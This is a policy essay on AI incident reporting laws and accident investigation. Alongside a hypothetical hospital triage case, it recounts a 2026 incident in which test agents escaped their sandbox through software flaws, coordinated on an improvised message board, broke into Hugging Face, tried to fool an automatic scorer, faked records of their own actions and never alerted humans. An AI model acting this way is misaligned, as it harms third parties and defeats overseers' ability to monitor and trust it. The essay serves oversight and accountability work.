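Under California's law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A wrong ranking is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, so the law wouldn't require a report even if the woman had died. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would also have excluded the case, because it required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

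| Rules | Who must report the triage accident | Must anyone prove the cause first? | Would other hospitals learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the assistant isn't a medical device | Hospital and software firm, and the model provider if it has a systemic-risk model and knows | No, a reasonable likelihood is enough | Only if an authority or company warns them |
| EU medical device law | Software firm | No, suspicion is enough | Yes, if the firm corrects the product and they use it |
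| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | No report is due | No |

If the assistant is a medical device, an American hospital and the software firm would still have to report the injury under the FDA's rules.

A hospital may voluntarily report to California's Office of Emergency Services, since members of the public can use the same reporting system as developers. But *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the office can share developers' reports with parts of government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets only an annual summary that combines the reports. LawAI wants developers to report certain observable events, such as a model bypassing its controls, even if no one is hurt.

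There is demand for wider sharing of incident information. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked incident and information sharing second in importance for AI security. Several of its authors work for Irregular, whose customers announced the same fault in Irregular's test environment weeks apart.

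### Where a dispute can stop a report

The software firm can report without the model provider's agreement on the cause. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, and the firm is the first to judge whether it did. If its engineers sincerely believe the nurse was at fault, they can conclude that there is nothing to report.

The Commission's draft gives them some support. It treats a system as the cause of harm if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the system's failure, but it excludes unexpected use and unexpected user errors. The firm's argument would be weak in the triage case, because one of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, leading a doctor to miss a condition. A nurse who trusts the ranking is doing what the product encourages. "User error" would be a stronger reason not to report if the nurse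 had entered another patient's symptoms, although a better-designed screen might have prevented that too.

The hospital's separate duty to inform the authority is the main safeguard against a mistaken or self-serving judgement by the firm. This safeguard works only if the hospital recognises that the assistant contributed to the accident.

The companies may also disagree about which of them is the integrator. Suppose the hospital had bought a general office assistant and its staff had set it up to rank patients. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider in place of the original supplier. The hospital would then have to file the Article 73 report. The supplier would have to give the hospital technical documentation, targeted access for testing, and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers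 must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

That exception gives software firms a reason to set narrow conditions of use. By adding one sentence to those conditions, the firm can avoid both the duty to report and the duty to help the hospital investigate. If the hospital doesn't realise that its role has changed, it might not report either.

Thresholds caused problems in a much larger incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

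OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office, but it isn't clear that it had to. Nobody was hurt, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents, but neither is binding.

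The Act's duties generally apply to models on the market, but the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The duty applies more clearly to a second model, which OpenAI released during the incident. MLex (2026) describes a wider debate about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers a model that escapes its test and affects real systems.

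OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Not reporting it may have been lawful, but OpenAI did report a later attack on a public library. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Follow-up questions are normal, but the Commission wouldn't have needed to ask for a count if it had received complete reports.

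These laws mostly don't require anyone to report near misses. If the nurse had noticed the wrong ranking and moved the woman up the list, the woman would have been unharmed and nobody would have had to report anything, even though the model would have had the same fault. OpenAI did report an incident in which AI agents hijacked a German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, so none clearly applied.

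Small harms can also add up without triggering a report. Suppose 200 hospitals use products built on the updated model, and at each one, two patients a month wait an extra hour without serious injury. The update then delays 400 patients a month, but no single event crosses the reporting threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gomez and colleagues that says neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that fall below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes a similar criticism of the Commission's draft. American carmakers, by contrast, must regularly send their regulator totals of claims.

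### Can a report be used against the company?

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that a model provider does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. The code of practice has the same rule. Article 73, which covers integrators, contains no such statement.

Under this protection, filing a report proves nothing by itself, but the facts in the report could still hurt the company. If the software firm writes that its engineers knew the assistant sometimes missed sepsis, a patient's lawyer will focus on that sentence despite the disclaimer. The AI Act has no equivalent of the American rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. A claimant under the EU's Product Liability Directive could ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, which might well include the report.

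California exempts reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a public records request. But SB 53 doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce one.

Companies that expect a lawsuit therefore have a reason to report as little as the law allows. California's SB 53 requires very little. A developer must say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the company was using the model internally, and add a "short and plain" account of events. LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets the state require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The European code asks for much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The analysis can follow the first report, which makes sense in a dispute because the regulator can act on the danger while the companies are still arguing about the cause.

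Bastians and Herbosch suggest going further and shielding companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation does, or at least treating them as acting in good faith. This would remove one reason not to report, but the patient could still bring a claim against the software firm, and the model provider could still use the firm's report in their dispute over who pays.

### How much do companies disclose?

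*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that companies reported fewer than 2% of AI incidents in their filings for investors. The figure does not cover reports to safety regulators. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an injury to one patient may not matter much to investors in a large company.

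The study collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. It could compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings from both before and after. The companies reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. In about half of these 1,901 cases, they never disclosed even the general type of risk involved.

The researchers also checked whether a company had warned of that type of risk before the incident. Companies had done so for 58% of incidents in which they provided the system, but only 24% of those in which they only deployed one. This fits the idea that companies look less closely at risks in products they buy, although the two groups also differ in size and business. About three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the US securities regulator, so the results provide little evidence about most software firms and hospitals.

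Allmendinger and colleagues also cite evidence that public disclosure can improve safety. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Under the AI Act, reports go to the authorities rather than the public, which puts less public pressure on companies but may make their reports franker.

Sidhu and colleagues didn't count incidents. They compared definitions and found that the main databases and laws disagree about whether an incident requires actual harm. Two versions of the triage accident show how much this matters:

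| Definition | The woman needs intensive care | The nurse corrects the ranking in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Counts | Counts |
| AIAAIC, another public database | Counts once it becomes public | Counts once it becomes public |
| OECD | Counts | Doesn't count, though it may be a "hazard" |
| EU AI Act | Counts | Doesn't count |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

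There is also no agreement on whether an update that harms patients at 40 hospitals counts as one incident or 40. Integrators would probably see 40 separate product problems, while an investigator looking at the model would see one. An official comparing totals from two databases can't tell whether one recorded more failures or just counted them differently.

Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Better monitoring by model providers therefore can't replace reports from customers, especially for harms outside the software, such as a patient who waited too long.

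Schwab and colleagues studied the law in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. By the end of July 2026, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Duties to report incidents usually came from older rules for particular sectors, so they fell on the companies that apply AI rather than those that build the models. In such a country, the hospital or the software firm might have to report the triage accident, while the model provider would have no duty to report it or look for the same fault elsewhere.

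Neither the study of filings nor the two reviews can show what share of reportable incidents companies report to safety regulators. Outsiders can't calculate that share, because the European reports are confidential and California's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

### Which company does the record name?

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer and the alleged deployer of a system. In the triage case, "developer" could mean the model provider, the software firm or both. AIAAIC uses similar categories. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025 as a model for governments and companies, is also built around the AI system as a whole. None of the three requires filers to distinguish the company that trained the model from the one that built the product. The European Commission wants its own reporting to align with the OECD framework.

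Allmendinger and colleagues had to work out who provided and who deployed each system from the incident records and the articles those records cited. They didn't rely on the databases' labels, partly because the AI Incident Database had listed hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta. Even their version identifies only the provider and deployer of the finished system. Adding companies that supplied a component, such as a general-purpose model, didn't change their results, but they were studying what companies tell investors. Someone who wants to know whether a model is causing accidents in several products needs to know who supplied the components.

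Suppose a database contains twelve failures of AI hospital assistants from twelve software firms. If the entries name only the products, the failures look unrelated. If they also give the model and its version, a researcher might notice that nine of the products used the same model and that all nine failed within a month of its update. Naming only the model can also mislead, because readers would not see that other firms used the same version safely because they had added a check in ordinary code.

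A useful entry would therefore name the model and its version, the integrator, and the deployer separately, and state which company supplied each fact. In a dispute, the hospital may not know which model the product uses, and the software firm may refuse to say. The database can then mark the model as unknown, which is more useful than listing the software firm as the developer and letting readers assume it built everything.

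## Who should investigate when the companies disagree?

A duty to report an accident doesn't settle who investigates it. Usually each company examines its own part. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was unusual because four separate inquiries covered the same events.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and could get software only through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. They escaped through flaws in Artifactory and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. JFrog was a component maker, OpenAI had both trained the models and built the test environment, and Hugging Face was an outsider.

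### Who told whom, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to one of the hacking tests. On-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
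| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and told JFrog about the flaw they had used |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
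| 20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company. They compared evidence and made the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | JFrog announced a fix for all its customers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, counted the ten days from the attack. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so the delay came mainly from failing to notice what its models had done. That is still a serious failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

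OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July, but as supplier and customer. Three days later, they found that both had seen the same stolen credentials and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, sharing it might have revealed the connection sooner.

### What the three companies found out for themselves

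Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared within days of the attack. By then the company had closed the weaknesses in its own systems, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could do all this without knowing who the attacker was, but it couldn't tell from its logs why the attack had started or whether the same models had reached anyone else.

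AI companies' safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

JFrog's inquiry had the narrower purpose of repairing Artifactory. The company announced in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that its cloud customers were already protected and that it had told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. This is coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and the maker prepares a repair before attackers learn the details. Of the four inquiries, JFrog's did the most to help other companies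 using the faulty component.

JFrog praised the speed of the process and wrote that OpenAI had reported the flaws "immediately", but the reporting was quick only if measured from when OpenAI's security staff recognised a flaw. Agents had been using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet since May. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, and two days later agents got out through another.

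In these accounts, none of the three companies blamed another, although they had grounds for a dispute. OpenAI could point to previously unknown flaws in JFrog's product. JFrog observed that agents could use even "an upload credential left behind" as a shared memory, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had given its agents a shared credential, which they used to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. JFrog's component was faulty, and OpenAI had set up its environment badly. JFrog could fix Artifactory and OpenAI could isolate its tests without deciding which problem mattered more. They also had a business relationship to protect, so companies may be less polite when someone demands compensation.

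OpenAI's report covered the most, because only OpenAI could see inside the tests. The company disclosed the missed warnings and admitted that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the message board mattered. It also promised stricter isolation, clearer authority to stop a test, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But in this report OpenAI was judging its own conduct and fixes.

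### Six days inside OpenAI

At the end of July OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic had also asked to investigate its models' break-ins, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms:

- They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.
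- OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week.
- They could answer seven questions, about which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed.
- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.
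- They could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public.

The investigation was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. To check whether this was enough, the investigators took random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. In an early check, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. A larger check by OpenAI found that about 30% of messages could be traced. After the investigators wrote in their draft that they might be missing important events, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

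The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. On that last visit, the investigators also learned that agents had faked some of the records of their own actions. A report based on the first set of files could have missed this. The right to publish a limitation gave the investigators some bargaining power, and any outsider who depends on a company for evidence could use a similar right.

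Their report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, by Fortune's count, and most of what it added was about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

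These findings support repairs that investigators would miss if they looked only for software flaws. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were probably impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. Removing those tasks would help even if the environment were perfectly sealed. Investigators who rely on an agent's log now also have to check whether the agent altered it.

The investigators acknowledged limits in their own work. They had so much text that they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the research model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

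The most serious criticism of the terms is that OpenAI didn't let the investigators assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. As a result, no outsider could examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is probably the most useful question for another AI company's security team. OpenAI also got credit for inviting an independent investigation even though it set the limits. In its defence, OpenAI had no obvious obligation to let anyone in, it handed over far more evidence than it first planned to, and the investigators stated the exclusions plainly.

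Wijk and colleagues acknowledged another drawback of relying on an invitation. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this knowledge affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

### METR's proposal and the embedded assessors

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. They would try to trace the behaviour to specific parts of the model's training and judge whether the planned repairs would remove the cause. METR thinks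 a full investigation could take weeks or months. A narrower one would come first to establish basic facts.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one week, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
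| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Not covered |
| Judge whether planned repairs address the cause | Excluded |

The training questions matter because Anthropic traced part of the Claude break-ins to a training decision when it changed its diagnosis.

Anthropic has since given METR more access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

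Companies have had different powers over METR's published work:

| METR publication | The company's power | What METR disclosed about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it | That the approval was required |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public | Any redactions important to the conclusions |
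| Review of an Anthropic risk report, October | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Anthropic made no redactions |
| Study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Anthropic could redact information that wasn't public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the October review came from an earlier agreement. METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the better guide to the new terms. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. In an accident investigation, the same rule could remove the details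 a competitor needs to check its own models for the same training fault.

None of these publications investigated the Claude break-ins. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, contained no report on the break-ins in late November. The list omits some of METR's work, so this is only weak evidence that no such report existed.

OpenAI followed with its own pilot. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

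OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the kind of access employees have, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but also thought the terms fell short of the promise.

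There is a good case for placing assessors inside the companies before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Assessors already on site could also ask for records before staff delete them, and wouldn't need to negotiate access during a crisis.

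However, access can make the assessor dependent on the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties. It doesn't take payment for these assessments, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it isn't financially dependent on a single AI company. But even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient if it needs to be invited back, as Wijk and colleagues recognised. This is a bigger worry than money. Using several assessors reduces the damage if one becomes too friendly, though the company still chooses them all.

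### Do these investigations reach integrators and deployers?

The plans published so far cover training, tests and the models that AI companies use internally, but none describes investigating an accident in a customer's product. An assessor at OpenAI could discover the kind of update that contributed to the clinic's accident, but not the mistakes made by the clinic or the software firm.

Integrators can still use the findings. The agents were willing to join other agents in an attack, which is a good reason for a software firm to restrict how its own agents communicate. But the firm has to find that lesson in a 91-page report about a hacking test and work out whether it applies to the public version of the model, which has safeguards that OpenAI switched off for the test.

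Anthropic and Hugging Face are in early discussions about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face has been affected by an AI accident and knows many of the people who build on models. But it would be inspecting only a model provider. An investigator of the clinic's accident needs evidence from the provider, the software firm and the clinic, so an agreement with just one of them isn't enough.

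### Reporting a model's flaws to everyone exposed

JFrog could warn its customers because the flaw was in a product with known versions. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI, with standard flaw reports and rules for researchers, AI company disclosure programmes that protect those researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure matters most in a dispute because some flaws carry over from one company's model to another's, so telling only the first provider leaves the others exposed.

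In the clinic's case, the software firm would report that since a certain date the model had more often failed to follow instructions placed early in a long text. The report would include the model's name, the settings, an example and how often the failure occurred. A coordinating body would send it to the provider, to other providers that could run the same example, and to integrators. The body could do this before anyone decided whether the missing check was the bigger mistake.

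Model flaws are harder to handle than flaws in ordinary software. A provider may fail to reproduce a rare flaw, or may call it expected behaviour, as Anthropic did with MCP. There may be no patch that removes it. If the provider disputes a report, a coordinator could publish it as disputed, with both sides' test results, and integrators could add a safeguard in the meantime. The number of weak or duplicate reports would probably be a bigger problem, and sorting them would take paid staff.

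The reports could also expose customers' private details, but most don't need the original log. The software firm could recreate the failure with invented patients and send the log of that instead. This won't work for failures that depend on one long and unusual conversation, so somebody must still keep the original log for an investigator to inspect.

This proposal legally protects researchers who report flaws. An injured patient could still sue the provider, so the protection should do little to weaken deterrence. It would be more useful if it also covered integrators, since a suspension like FoloToy's gives them a reason not to report flaws. A provider could promise not to suspend a customer merely for reporting a flaw, while keeping the right to act if the customer ignores the danger.

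### A public investigation board

Unlike an invited assessor, a board modelled on air accident investigation would have the power to demand records from every company in the supply chain, order them to keep the model version involved, and publish without their permission. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board of this kind. Companies could contribute experts, as they do under the party system, but the board would control the tests and do the analysis. In the Hugging Face case, it could have examined the decision of 27 June.

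The United States tried a weaker version for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 executive order, combined officials with industry experts but couldn't compel companies to give evidence. In 2024 the board found that an intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable. Microsoft corrected an inaccurate public statement about the cause only after the board had questioned it repeatedly. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating intrusions into American telephone networks. A new board would need powers and a budget set by law. Otherwise a government could take away its independence as easily as a company could withdraw METR's access.

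Companies would be more open with a board if courts couldn't use its conclusions against them, but this protection could weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of two companies with one fault each, a repair was profitable if investigators blamed the right company 80% of the time, but not if they did so only 60% of the time. If the board's conclusions would raise the courts' accuracy from 60% to 80%, excluding them would make the repair unprofitable.

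That comparison assumes the board would reach equally good conclusions if companies knew a court would read them, which is unlikely. The American aviation rule, which keeps only the conclusions out of court, is a sensible compromise because victims can still sue with better evidence than they could have gathered alone. A legislature should not go further and protect the logs, since a company could then keep damaging records out of court by giving them to the board.

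A board would also be slow and could investigate only a few cases. METR's May 2026 report alone listed 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. An investigation that took four years, as that of USAir 427 did, would end after everyone had stopped using the model. The board could publish the basic facts within weeks and reserve full investigations for deaths, for failures that appear in several companies' products, and for disputes in which a company refuses to share evidence. It should also investigate some smaller incidents chosen at random, because otherwise it will miss faults that have so far caused little harm.

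### Contracts that apply before anyone agrees on fault

A new agency takes years to create, but a model provider and a software firm can change their contract now. It could require both companies to do the following after a suspected accident:

- Notify the other company within a fixed time, such as two days, even if the cause is unknown.
- Keep the relevant logs, instructions, permissions and settings, and suspend automatic deletion.
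- Keep the model version available for tests, or store it so that an independent expert can run it.
- Agree on a factual timeline before lawyers argue about responsibility.
- Warn other customers if the same fault could affect them.

The contract should also state that a notice isn't an admission of fault. As with reports to regulators, this gives a company less reason to wait, but it doesn't keep the facts out of court or reduce what an injured patient can claim.

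The companies can keep logs without handing them over, which answers much of the concern about customers' privacy. The clinic, the software firm and the provider could each keep their own records and exchange only digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone edits it. If the dispute continued, an independent expert could inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them since the exchange. The fingerprints can't reveal changes made before the exchange, and some of the agents at OpenAI faked their records while they were still working, so the companies would also need logs that the agent can't reach.

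If a customer has asked the provider to store nothing, the contract could let them switch on temporary storage after an accident. That would help catch a repeat of the failure, but the original request would exist only in the customer's own logs.

A small software firm can't make a large provider accept these clauses, but large customers can. Hospitals, for example, could refuse to buy an assistant without them. If providers then put the same clauses in their standard terms, smaller firms would benefit too. In Europe, the AI Act will require a written agreement between the suppliers and integrators of high-risk systems. That agreement is an obvious place for these duties, and regulators could publish template clauses so that small firms don't have to negotiate each one.

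A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and the patient with the blood clot had no say in what the provider and the software firm promised each other. If both companies would rather keep an accident quiet, they can agree not to enforce the clause on warning other customers. The clause would be harder to ignore if it also required them to send the notice to a regulator or a body that coordinates flaw reports.
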